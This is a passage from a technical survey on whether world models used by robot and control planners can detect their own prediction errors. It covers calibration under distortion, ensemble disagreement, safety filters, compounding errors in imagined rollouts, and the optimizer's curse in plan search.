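A fixed score can still give a useful warning if the recordings include the hidden condition. Suppose 10% of the recorded stops on grey floors happened on ice and took 1.5 metres, while the rest took 1.0. A model that fits these recordings predicts a standard deviation of 0.15 metres, which exceeds the 0.1-metre limit used earlier. The planner would be cautious on every grey floor, whether dry or icy. If no recording contains ice, the caution has to come from another source, such as the hypotheses about unseen worlds that Cohen and Hutter give their idealised agent.

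Whether a change is hidden also depends on what the engineer measures. If the camera picks up a faint shine from the ice but the encoder discards it, a score computed from the latent state cannot reflect it, although one computed from the image might. A thermometer in the floor would also reveal the ice.

The argument covers only predictions made before the change has affected the robot. Once the robot has slid further than expected, the next x includes images of the slide, so the score may rise, but this isn't guaranteed.

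### Confidence on distorted data

Uncertainty estimates have trouble even with visible changes, which are the easier case. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran an early large comparison of uncertainty methods under such changes. They trained image classifiers on two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each.

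The table gives the classifier's expected calibration error across the distorted test sets. This error is calculated by grouping predictions by confidence, finding the gap in each group between the average confidence and the fraction of correct answers, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. A classifier that is always 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an expected calibration error of 0.30.

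| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Single network, recalibrated | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Ovadia and colleagues rescaled the recalibrated network's confidence using undistorted held-out images. This worked well on ordinary test images and mild distortions, but the error grew considerably as the distortion increased. On a third data set, of clicks on advertisements, they simulated change by replacing some of the categories with random ones, and recalibration made the predicted probabilities worse.

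Ensembles did best on most measures, and five members gave most of the benefit. Networks with twice as many filters did not match them, so the advantage did not come from size alone. But every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the data moved further from the training set. In a test on bacterial DNA that mixed 10 known groups with 60 new ones, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when it was at least 90% confident.

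The results show that good calibration on held-out recordings is weak evidence that a model will stay well calibrated after conditions change. However, the models tested were classifiers rather than world models, and no planner chose the test cases.

### Evidence that world models can flag their errors

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, report more encouraging results. They use "hallucination" for a predicted future that looks plausible but departs from the real dynamics, and argue that it comes mainly from gaps in the training data. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks, including robot control and arcade games, and found three kinds of failure:

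- The encoder can replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. Given a new maze, the model may reproduce the player and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- The model can ignore the action and predict much the same future whatever the player does.
- A long prediction can include impossible events, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a point in Pong.

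Hansen and Wang tested three warning signals, none of which needs extra training. The round-trip residual is the distance between a predicted latent state and the state obtained by decoding it into an image and encoding that image again. The model produces each prediction by refining random noise in several steps, and flow instability measures how much the estimate still changes in the later steps. Inter-seed variance is the spread among predictions that start from different noise. Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the usual amount of movement in the task, because busy scenes raise all three.

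On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the error of the predicted video. Hansen and Wang also measured how well the signals identified two kinds of failure, aggregating the results by task. They counted actions as ignored if shuffling them raised the model's error by less than about 10%, and a prediction as divergent if it was no better than repeating the last frame.

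| Signal | AUROC, ignored actions | AUROC, divergent predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Movement in the scene | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The signals clearly beat nearest-neighbour distance. But for divergent predictions, flow instability and inter-seed variance did only slightly better than movement in the scene, which does not measure the model's uncertainty. The round-trip residual did slightly worse than movement. One likely reason is that repeating the last frame is hard to beat when little moves, so whether a prediction is labelled divergent depends partly on movement. The number of training frames did barely better than chance. If gaps in the data explain the failures, the variety of situations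 must matter more than the amount of video.

The round-trip residual also rose in new environments. It averaged 3.9 on ten tasks the model had never seen, compared with 1.3 on ten familiar tasks. An engineer would want this response to a visible change, and it occurred even though the encoder can replace new scenes with familiar ones.

The signals also helped repair the model. Hansen and Wang collected 50 recordings of each new task, using the round-trip residual to choose actions whose outcomes the model was likely to predict incorrectly. They then trained the model further and used it for planning, with scores between 0 and 1.

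| Recordings added | Planning score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Robot takes no action | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen by the residual | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of these | 0.390 |

Planning performed about 90% as well with data chosen using the residual as with expert or human data. Adding recordings of random actions made planning worse than adding no new data. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

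This is good evidence that a world model's errors can be predictable when they come from gaps in its data. But the detection tests used held-out sequences from the training tasks, where the dynamics had not changed. The correlation of 0.80 also pools 200 tasks, so part of it may reflect differences in difficulty between tasks, whereas a planner has to compare actions within one task.

### Disagreement away from the usual behaviour

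Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, made that stricter comparison as part of a wider audit of world models. Vakalis tested five predictors from the PreJEPA family on Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The predictors were trained from different starting weights on the same fixed image encoder. Vakalis ran five-step action sequences in both the simulator and the models, then checked whether the predictors disagreed most where their predicted features were most wrong.

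Disagreement among the models ranked their errors well when the actions came from a policy trained for the task (rank correlation 0.678), but hardly at all when the actions were random (0.027, 95% interval −0.029 to 0.080). In a follow-up test that varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, the correlation weakened as either moved away from the usual behaviour.

Even with a correlation near zero, disagreement may have been high for random actions generally, and a threshold could then reject all of them. But a planner that had to choose among unfamiliar actions could not use disagreement to find the safer ones.

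An obvious fix is to add an out-of-distribution score, which measures distance from the training data. Vakalis combined this score with disagreement, weighting the two equally, and the overall rank correlation within the PreJEPA family rose by 0.024. Vakalis then applied the formula, without changing it, to three models from each of two other families, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, on the same running task.

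| Score | Correlation with error, TD-MPC2 | Correlation with error, LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement alone | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Disagreement and distance combined | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

Adding a distance score to disagreement lowered the correlation by 0.020 for TD-MPC2 and 0.028 for LeWorldModel, and both 95% intervals were below zero. The losses are small, but an engineer who had tuned the formula on PreJEPA would have expected gains. Vakalis recommends using disagreement by default and retesting any added distance score for each family of models.

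Disagreement remained informative for both of the other families, even though their tests included unusual situations and actions, so the near-zero correlation PreJEPA showed under random actions does not hold for every model family. Vakalis tested these scores on only one simulated robot, with five-step predictions and one way of combining them. The tests measure how well a score ranks errors, but not whether it has the right size or leads to better plans.

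Vakalis also found that PreJEPA's predicted outcomes for different actions lay closer together than the real outcomes. The predictions moved towards the training data, while the real trajectories did not. A distance score applied to those predictions would therefore make the future look more familiar than it was. Seo and colleagues had warned of the same danger with their simulated car.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

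Sun and colleagues (2025) tested an AI weather model whose training data excluded the strongest tropical cyclones. According to *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), the model could not forecast storms of Category 5, the highest class, and Sun and colleagues concluded that such models cannot extrapolate from weaker storms.

The same physics governed weak and strong cyclones, but the model failed because its training data covered only part of the range of intensities. A Category 5 storm begins as a weaker one, so its first images may resemble the training data. An uncertainty score computed at the start of the forecast could then be low even though the storm is about to intensify beyond the range the data covered.

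Whether an event falls outside the training data is not always obvious. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines Dubai's record rainfall in 2024. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. If it is absent from only one region's record, a model may be able to apply what it learned from similar events elsewhere. This is the "translocation" in the title. A distance score that treats location as an important feature could flag such an event even though the model predicts it well.

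*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares a leading physics-based ensemble with three newer AI models that produce many possible forecasts, using 178 cyclones. The best AI model, FGN, gave a better forecast of the storm's location for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. But it underestimated the strongest winds at short and intermediate range, and the spread of its forecasts did not match its errors.

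FGN combines four separately trained networks, much like the ensembles described earlier. All four learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that itself underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. Further training on other data did not remove the bias, and Chalumeau and colleagues suspect that ERA5 still influences the networks. To the extent that the four networks share this bias, comparing them will not reveal it.

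AI models can forecast some extreme weather well. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained partly on a database of historical cyclones. Its forecasts were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later. However, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* reports that models built on equations still do better on record-breaking weather. This fits Hansen and Wang's view that more relevant data prevents many errors, but nobody can collect data on an event that has not yet happened.

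### When the robot moves differently than before

Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car that steers around obstacles, then changed the dynamics by adding a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. In that zone, the car reaches an obstacle in four steps when the model predicts six. They compared several safety filters, including UNISafe, which treats high ensemble disagreement as a danger in itself.

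Ensemble disagreement hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below UNISafe's alarm threshold until the car hit the obstacle. Cao and Bansal mapped disagreement across positions and directions of travel and found it low almost everywhere, with no noticeable difference between the zone and the rest of the floor. The ensemble members had all learned the old speed, so they made the same wrong prediction.

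The score could not rise before the car's first fast step because the change was still hidden. After that, the images showed the car further along than predicted, so the score could have risen, but it did not. A plausible reason is that each new position was familiar and only the distance between positions was unusual.

A second filter, ACoFi, failed for a related reason. It adjusts its safety threshold when an estimate of the car's safety conflicts with a later one from the same value function. Cao and Bansal observed no conflict for several steps after the car entered the zone. The value function had learned inside the wrong world model, so its estimates of the car's safety could agree with each other even when they were wrong.

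In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal created a mismatch by changing how much time one model step represented or by feeding the model images that were a few steps old. This time UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters, but it often left the task unfinished because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and handing control to its backup policy, which stalled the arm. Cao and Bansal suggest that the ensemble's predictions disagreed more often because the task involved more complex images, movements and contacts.

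Cao and Bansal's hardware experiment separates visible from hidden changes more clearly. A robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. For each of three conditions, they replayed 20 action sequences that had missed the bin and 20 that had succeeded, and counted how many misses each filter prevented.

- **Ordinary conditions.** All the filters prevented a substantial number of misses.
- **A sudden, forceful throw.** UNISafe prevented many misses because it detected the jerk as an unfamiliar action. ACoFi and a filter with no means of adapting mostly failed.
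- **Images ten steps old, or about two thirds of a second.** UNISafe's performance fell sharply. In a run that Cao and Bansal examined closely, its score stayed below the threshold although the predictions were wrong.

An old image is out of date but otherwise looks like any other image, so an uncertainty score is unlikely to rise. The replays cannot show whether UNISafe would also have stalled, because the recorded actions continued regardless of what had happened before.

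### Comparing predictions with what happened

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the model's error directly. At each step the model predicts the next latent state, ẑₜ. After the robot acts, the encoder computes the latent state zₜ with the help of the new image. The observed error is

eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖.

The filter uses recent errors to decide how far the next prediction might be off. Adaptive conformal inference, described earlier, turns them into a radius q, capped at a maximum. The filter then searches all latent states within q of the next prediction for the one with the lowest safety value V:

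V̄ = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑₜ₊₁‖ ≤ q.

The backup policy takes over if V̄ falls to a threshold or below. Suppose V is 0.5 at the predicted state and can fall by 0.2 for each unit of distance. The lowest value within a radius of 1 is then 0.3, and within a radius of 2 it is 0.1. Cao and Bansal used a threshold of 0.15 for the simulated arm, at which the filter would intervene only with the larger radius.

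When the car entered the slippery zone, the observed error rose sharply, the radius grew and the filter steered the car away in time. In the arm simulation, the filter had the fewest failures under ordinary conditions. After the mismatches, it had the highest success rate, although UNISafe had fewer failures. With the old images on the real arm, the filter prevented twice as many misses as the next-best filter.

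Comparing the predicted and encoded states can also miss errors. The encoder receives the prediction ẑₜ as well as the image, which may shift its output towards the prediction and make the error look smaller. If the encoder discards an obstacle, the two states can agree while both omit it. The error can also rise for harmless reasons, as it did when the tomato bounced unpredictably in the dustpan. Searching for the lowest value also raised computation time on the real arm from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, though this was fast enough to control it.

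Observed errors could also become new training data. Hansen and Wang's results suggest that a few dozen recordings can repair much of a model. However, their method sends the robot where its warning signals are high, and those signals would not single out an icy floor that looks dry, so someone would first have to notice the robot sliding.

The most serious limitation is that the filter can compute an error only after the robot has acted, and Cao and Bansal themselves call the method reactive. The car avoided the obstacle because the obstacle was several steps inside the edge of the zone. If it had stood just inside the edge, the collision might have been the first evidence that anything had changed. The filter begins each run with its largest radius, so it is cautious before it has computed any errors. But a long stretch of dry floor can shrink the radius before the robot reaches the ice,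 as in the earlier example.

A method that learns from outcomes therefore cannot check an irreversible first action. Sometimes the robot can make the first action small, for example by braking briefly at low speed before it crosses a new floor, or by touching the partition before it pushes. This helps only if the small action is harmless and reveals the same change as the large one. A light touch may show that the partition is solid, but not whether it would break under the robot's full weight.

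## Long imagined rollouts

A world model's predictions can go badly wrong even when the environment has not changed, because small errors build up over a long rollout. Most of the uncertainty scores described so far apply to one step at a time, and they can stay low while the imagined trajectory moves away from the real one.

### How one-step errors compound

Suppose a model's prediction is off by δ = 1 centimetre at every step, always in the same direction. Let L be the factor by which one step of motion multiplies a difference in position that is already there. The error after n steps is then

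eₙ = L eₙ₋₁ + δ = δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

| L | Error after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 cm | 4.5 cm | 5.0 cm |
| 1.0 | 5 cm | 10 cm | 25 cm |
| 1.2 | 7.4 cm | 26 cm | 472 cm |

L is below 1 for a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, where different starting points lead to the same resting place. It is about 1 for a robot on open floor and above 1 for a pole balanced on its end, where a small lean grows. A perfectly calibrated one-step estimate would be 1 centimetre in all three cases, but the error after 25 steps ranges from 5 centimetres to 4.7 metres. An engineer who also knows how fast errors grow can work out how many steps to trust. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (Wang, 2026) does this for models with known symmetries.

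A one-step score also doesn't measure the error that a rollout already contains. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will just clear the door frame, but the real robot catches on the frame and stops. In the rollout, the robot continues across the next room at 10 centimetres a step. All five members of an ensemble receive the same imagined state, a robot on familiar open floor, and predict its next movement correctly, so their disagreement is close to zero. It is still close to zero ten steps later, when the imagined robot is a metre from the real one. Every member's input contains the error from the door, so the error cancels out when their predictions are compared, like the shared error on the ice.

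PETS can avoid this problem in the variant where each particle stays with one ensemble member for the whole rollout. If one member predicts the collision, its particles stay at the door while the others move on, and the spread grows with every step. This fails if all five members miss the collision. Plan2Explore and UNISafe use one-step disagreement, which would be high only for the single step at the door frame, if at all.

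### Latent rollouts that return to familiar ground

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one-step disagreement tracks the error of long rollouts in a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). This is the type of world model used by Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from camera images. Its latent state combines a memory of earlier steps with a randomly sampled part. The model corrects this state when a new image arrives. An imagined rollout has no new images, so the model relies on its own predictions.

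Berger and colleagues tested two versions of the RSSM on four simulated tasks, which were swinging up a pole on a cart and making three robots run or hop. The sampled part of the latent state consisted of continuous numbers in one version and discrete categories in the other. They trained each version five times on each task, with a million environment steps per run. For each run they also trained five small networks to predict the next latent state and measured how much these networks disagreed.

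For each run, they then picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar. They ran ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps from each state, with the agent's trained policy choosing the actions. This gave 500 values per time step in each setting. For comparison, they ran the same number of rollouts in which every one-step prediction started from a latent state corrected by a new image.

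To measure physical error, they trained a decoder to read the robot's body configuration from the latent state. They executed the same actions in the simulator and took the average absolute difference between predicted and actual body positions.

In the imagined rollouts, this physical error grew over time from both familiar and unfamiliar starts, but disagreement did not grow with it. Disagreement stayed low and steady from familiar starts, while from unfamiliar starts it began high but soon fell to the same level. The two versions of the model behaved similarly. Berger and colleagues plot the mean and standard deviation at each step, but do not report a correlation or other summary number.

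Some of the measured error may come from the decoder. But the image-corrected rollouts used the same decoder and stayed accurate from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, their error was high at first and then fell as new images arrived. A poor decoder therefore cannot easily explain why the error kept growing in the imagined rollouts.

Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starting states because disagreement was highest there, so some decline afterwards was to be expected. The familiar starting states are stronger evidence, since disagreement never rose while the error accumulated.

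Imagined rollouts systematically overestimated the reward, while image-corrected rollouts predicted it accurately. Berger and colleagues measured this by subtracting the simulator's reward from the model's predicted reward, using 1,000 random starting states in each of the five runs, or 5,000 values per time step. They compared rewards at single steps, but a model that overestimates the reward at most steps will also overestimate the total return.

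Berger and colleagues attribute both results to an attractor, a region of latent space towards which rollouts drift. In their account, the states in this region are common in the training data, and the ensemble members make similar predictions there. Much of that data comes from an agent that has learned to run well, so familiar states tend to have high rewards. A rollout that starts with a stumbling robot might then end with a robot running at full speed, while the real robot is on the ground. The overestimates may also arise partly because the policy, which was trained inside the model, learned to choose actions whose rewards the model overestimates.

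The evidence for the attractor itself is visual. Berger and colleagues took the best training run for each task, projected its latent states onto a plane and drew arrows for the typical movement from one step to the next. An imagined rollout from an unfamiliar start joined the main streams of arrows. They made the same kind of plot for one ensemble trained on a running robot's measured physical state, such as its joint angles. That ensemble's rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable, with large errors and high disagreement. They call these plots observations rather than definitive findings. The numerical tests did not include a model of measured physical state, so the contrast between the two types of model rests on the plots and on earlier research.

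If the contrast holds, it matters for many of the results in the earlier sections. MOPO and MOReL used models of measured physical state, and Lu and colleagues found that the penalties in both methods clearly correlated with the model's errors. An engineer who applies the same penalty to a model that learns from images cannot assume the same correlation. Berger and colleagues suspect that the cause is how an RSSM learns its latent states and that better uncertainty estimates alone won't remove it.

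In a smaller case study, *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and Nam also found that imagined states lose information. They trained one RSSM in a driving simulator and used a probe to detect obstacles from its latent state. The probe's AUROC was 0.85 on image-corrected states but fell steadily in imagined rollouts, to 0.71 after 15 steps. This was a single training run, and a probe may do worse on imagined states partly because they differ in form from those it was trained on. Still, a planner that searches such rollouts may be comparing routes with less and less information about the obstacles on them.

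These findings are compatible with Hansen and Wang's view that hallucinations concentrate where training data is sparse. The first error in a rollout can occur at an unfamiliar step, such as the one at the door frame, and persist into a familiar region. But errors also accumulated from familiar starts without any rise in disagreement, which suggests that some large errors begin at steps the ensemble would not flag.

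### Stopping the rollout

The most direct response is to end a rollout when its uncertainty passes a threshold. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) does this in a controller for a robot arm that handles moving objects. At each step, the system samples several possible futures and computes their variance. It ends the rollout when the variance passes the 90th percentile of training-set values, or after ten steps. Smooth motion therefore gets a longer rollout than motion after a collision. The rule is meant to save computation. The variance comes from random samples of one model rather than from disagreement among several.

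In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), Zymla, Thiele and Pitz used a threshold while training the world model itself. Training on long rollouts makes a model more robust to its own errors, but early in training the later steps of each rollout are mostly noise. Their model has five output networks on a shared base and predicts the measured state of ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. After a warm-up phase, each training rollout continued until disagreement between the five networks passed the threshold, with a minimum of 4 steps and a maximum of 32. The rollouts became longer as the model improved. The table gives the prediction error on normalised states for recordings not used in training.

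| Length of training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 steps after warm-up | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| 8 steps after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Set by disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

This experiment measured physical prediction error, and the adaptive method had the lowest error over 160 steps with 72% less computation than the 32-step method. The model trained on 8-step rollouts was the most accurate over 32 steps but the least accurate over 160, so short-range accuracy is a poor guide to long-range accuracy. The result shows that the threshold produced a better model, but it doesn't establish that the threshold identified the wrong predictions. Zymla and colleagues compared the adaptive method only with methods that used a fixed rollout length after any warm-up, so a schedule that lengthened the rollouts over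 time might have done as well.

In *Biased Dreams*, disagreement was high at the beginning of many rollouts from unfamiliar starts, but it soon fell. A rule that stops a rollout at the first sign of high disagreement could catch many of these, but it would have to act immediately. It would let the rollouts from familiar starts run to the end.

Stopping early also leaves the planner without a prediction of what comes next. If a rollout stops after four steps and the robot would hit a wall at the eighth, the planner needs some other estimate of what the remaining steps are worth. Many systems use a learned value, which can be wrong at the edge of the rollouts, as Sims and colleagues described. *ELVIS* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble to reduce the weight of distant predictions gradually instead of cutting them off. The system outperformed two leading agents on 14 simulated control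 tasks with camera images and improved the surface quality in a real sand-spraying task. These results do not show how well the ensemble tracked errors in the rollouts.

### Discarding unusual rollouts

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, let every rollout finish and then decide whether the agent should learn from it. They added five small networks to DreamerV3, a recent Dreamer agent built on an RSSM, and computed disagreement in the same way as Plan2Explore. The filter has two stages:

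1. For each depth t in the rollout, keep a running mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ of disagreement. Flag a state if its disagreement exceeds μₜ + 2σₜ.
2. Discard the whole rollout if at least 25% of its states are flagged.

A 16-step rollout is acceptable with up to three flagged states. Liu and colleagues allow this deliberately, because they also reward the agent for exploring states with high disagreement and want to keep rollouts that enter unfamiliar territory only briefly. But the rule would also keep a rollout that contains one serious error and then returns to familiar states, like the one in which the robot passes the door frame.

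The first stage compares each state with others at the same depth, so it finds unusual states rather than wrong ones. If all rollouts drift in the same way, none of them looks unusual. In any distribution, at most one value in five can lie two or more standard deviations above the mean, so once the running averages have settled, the filter can flag no more than about 20% of the states at any depth, however inaccurate the model is.

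Liu and colleagues evaluated the method by task performance. In a simulated motorway task, the agent drove 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3, and earned a reward of 476 instead of 375. The filter alone, without the exploration reward, also improved on DreamerV3. On six robot-control tasks, the average score rose from 456.5 to 607.9. But crash intensity on the motorway was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449. Per metre driven, it was nearly equal (6.1 and 6.3), so the higher scores do not indicate safer driving. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the rollouts the method discarded were less accurate than the ones it kept.

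They found that average disagreement rose with depth on all four of their benchmarks, whereas Berger and colleagues found it flat or falling. The exploration reward may explain the difference, because it trains the policy to seek states where the networks disagree. The results may also differ because the networks predicted different things, features of the next image in one case and the memory part of the latent state in the other. Neither paper tests these explanations.

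Discarding a rollout throws away any accurate predictions in it. WIMLE, described earlier, keeps all the imagined data but gives uncertain predictions less weight in training. Aghabozorgi and colleagues report that it solved 8 of 14 tasks on a benchmark of humanoid robots, compared with 4 and 5 for two strong competitors. This is also a task score, and Sims and colleagues showed that task scores can improve for reasons other than detecting errors.

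### Training uncertainty to grow with distance

If disagreement within an ensemble stays flat as errors grow, engineers can try to train the model to be more uncertain about more distant predictions. *Learning to Be Uncertain* (Wan, Gan and Zhan, 2026) pre-trains an ensemble on videos without recorded actions. The model predicts frames at randomly chosen distances into the future, and an extra loss term encourages its predicted variance to increase with that distance. After further training for control, it outperformed leading methods on three sets of simulated tasks, so the reported gain is again in task performance.

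A variance that grows with the number of imagined steps corrects one fault in the RSSM results, since it would at least be higher at step 50 than at step 1. It could give a planner sensible error margins on average. But the planner also has to choose between plans of the same length. If the variance depends mainly on the number of steps, it will be about the same for a plan that would really get the robot past the door and one that does so only in the imagined rollout.

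### Doubt that accumulates along the rollout

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, cite *Biased Dreams* and try to make each step inherit the uncertainty of the steps before it. Their method, LucidWM, works with models whose latent states consist of discrete categories. Such a model normally converts the outputs of its last layer into probabilities for each category. LucidWM reads them instead as amounts of evidence. If S is the total evidence and W a fixed constant, the doubt about a step is

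u = W / (W + S).

With W = 2, evidence of 38 gives a doubt of 0.05 and evidence of 2 gives a doubt of 0.5. A training penalty pulls evidence towards zero, but predicting recorded transitions well requires some evidence. Evidence should therefore stay high only for combinations of situation and action that the agent has experienced.

Apart from a small correction, the trust in a step is 1 − u, where u is the doubt about that step. The trust in a rollout is the product of the trust in its steps. After 15 steps with a doubt of 0.05 each, trust in the rollout is 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46. If one of those steps has a doubt of 0.5 instead, trust is about 0.24. Trust cannot recover within a rollout, so a doubtful step at the door frame would reduce trust in everything the model predicts for the next room, even though each later step looks familiar.

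Wen and colleagues tested this against prediction error. They imagined 15 steps from each of 480 real states per run, removed the fifth of the steps with the lowest trust and measured how much the average error of the rest fell. Selecting steps by accumulated trust reduced the error by 32%, while selecting them by single-step doubt reduced it by 19%. But errors usually grow with depth, and removing the deepest steps worked as well as using accumulated trust. The researchers therefore also compared only steps at the same depth, so that depth could not account for any reduction. Using trust still reduced the error by up to 23%, with some gain on all three tasks. This is the most direct evidence among these replies that a score can distinguish accurate from inaccurate predictions at the same point in a rollout.

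Another test replaced the planned actions in a rollout with random ones. LucidWM's doubt score rose in every reported combination of model and task, for example to 2.33 times its usual level for DreamerV3 on a running robot. Disagreement in a latent ensemble rose to only 1.04 times its usual level on the same task. A rise in the doubt score shows that it responds to unfamiliar actions, but the predictions for those actions may still be correct.

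They also started 48 rollouts from real states and chose the actions at random. In both LucidWM and the unmodified model, the rollouts moved far outside the region of experienced states and stayed there. So the attractor does not appear in every latent model under every choice of actions. In *Biased Dreams*, a trained policy chose the actions and may have helped bring the rollouts back to familiar behaviour.

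The score has two weaknesses as a safeguard. First, as with the methods that Bengs and colleagues criticised, the amount of evidence the model outputs depends on the penalty used in training, so a doubt of 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance of error. Second, LucidWM multiplies each predicted reward by the trust accumulated so far, which shrinks predicted harms as well as predicted gains. If a collision carries a 10-point penalty and trust has fallen to 0.24, the collision lowers the plan's score by only 2.4 points. This discounting is cautious only when zero reward is worse than what the alternatives offer, which is not the case when most rewards are penalties.

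The paper's best-known result comes from a navigation task in a simulated maze, where Wen and colleagues repainted the far half of a dead end after training. An agent that turned around when its uncertainty estimate stayed high for three frames reached the goal in 190 steps, while the same agent without this rule took 362. This is one pair of runs, and the estimate came from images the agent had already seen rather than from a long rollout. The repainted walls were also where the model predicted they would be. Turning back saved time because the unfamiliar corridor was a dead end, and the same rule would have slowed the agent if the corridor had led to the goal.

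## What a planner's search does to the signals

Most of the tests described so far measured uncertainty scores on recorded behaviour, random actions or the actions of a trained policy. A planner's search is a harder test, because it favours plans that look better than they are. If a detector screens the candidates first, the search favours the bad plans that the detector misses.

### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

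Suppose a planner compares N plans that are all equally good. The model's prediction for each plan has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The predictions are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the best one. On average, that prediction is too optimistic by about 0.85σ for 3 plans, 2.5σ for 100 and 3.2σ for 1,000. If every plan would leave the robot 1 metre from its goal and σ is 10 centimetres, the best of 1,000 plans will appear to end about 68 centimetres away.

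*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the highest. The chosen option falls short of its estimate by less when the options' true values are further apart, because a clearly better option tends to get the highest estimate despite the errors. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of their simulated figures, but this pattern remained.

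When all plans are equally good, the planner loses nothing by choosing an overrated one. It loses something when a poor plan with a lucky error beats a good plan. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, prove that the expected true cost of the chosen plan exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

2σ√(2 log N).

The bound assumes that the errors average zero, have no heavier tails than a normal distribution and do not depend on the plans' true costs. Only the part of the error that differs between plans matters, because an error shared by all candidates does not change which one the planner chooses. The bound grows slowly with N, from about 6.1σ for 100 plans to 7.4σ for 1,000. It also assumes a fixed list of candidates, which the cross-entropy method does not have. There, an error that makes one plan look too good can lead the planner to sample many similar plans in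 later rounds.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment of the estimates. In the simplest case, the true values of the plans vary around a known average with variance τ², and the adjustment keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of each estimate's distance from that average. If σ is the same for every plan, this corrects the forecast but leaves the same plan ranked first. If σ differs, the ranking can change. Suppose the average is 0 and τ = 1. A plan with an estimate of 3 and σ = 2 drops to 0.6, while a plan with an estimate of 1.5 and σ = 0.5 drops to 1.2 and now ranks first. But if the engineer wrongly believes that σ is 0.5 for the first plan too, that plan's adjusted value is 2.4 and it stays first. The adjustment therefore needs a correct uncertainty estimate for the particular plan that looks best.

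### A detector in front of a search

Suppose that 1% of candidate plans are so badly overrated that any of them would outscore every sound plan, and that a detector rejects 90% of these. Then one candidate in 1,000 is badly overrated and gets through. If the candidates are independent, the chance that a search of N plans includes at least one such plan is 1 − 0.999^N.

| Plans searched | No detector | Detector catches 90% | Detector catches 99% |
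|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 26% |

In this example, the planner executes an undetected bad plan whenever its search contains one, even though a plan drawn at random would almost certainly be sound or rejected. Searching ten times as many plans cancels the benefit of a detector that misses a tenth as many bad ones. To keep the risk of executing a bad plan at 1% in a search of 1,000, the detector would have to catch 99.9% of bad plans. An average detection rate therefore gives little protection unless it is extremely high or the search is small.

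Real searches can find fewer or more overrated plans than the search in this example. Overrated plans may be similar to one another, so that many searches find none. But once a cross-entropy search finds one that the detector accepts, the next round will contain more like it.

A penalty on uncertainty has a related weakness. Write the predicted reward of a plan as R + e, where R is the true reward and e is the model's error. With a penalty λu, the plan scores

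R + (e − λu),

so the search selects for errors that the penalty does not cover. The penalty still helps if it makes this remainder smaller. If it reduces the spread from σ to 0.4σ, the best of 1,000 equally good plans is overrated by about 1.3σ instead of 3.2σ.

Summary statistics can hide the difference between a typical plan and the chosen one. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that a rank correlation describes all the candidates, while the cross-entropy method acts on those with low predicted cost. A penalty that correlates well with the error across 3,000 candidates may still be useless for ranking the 30 with the lowest predicted cost.

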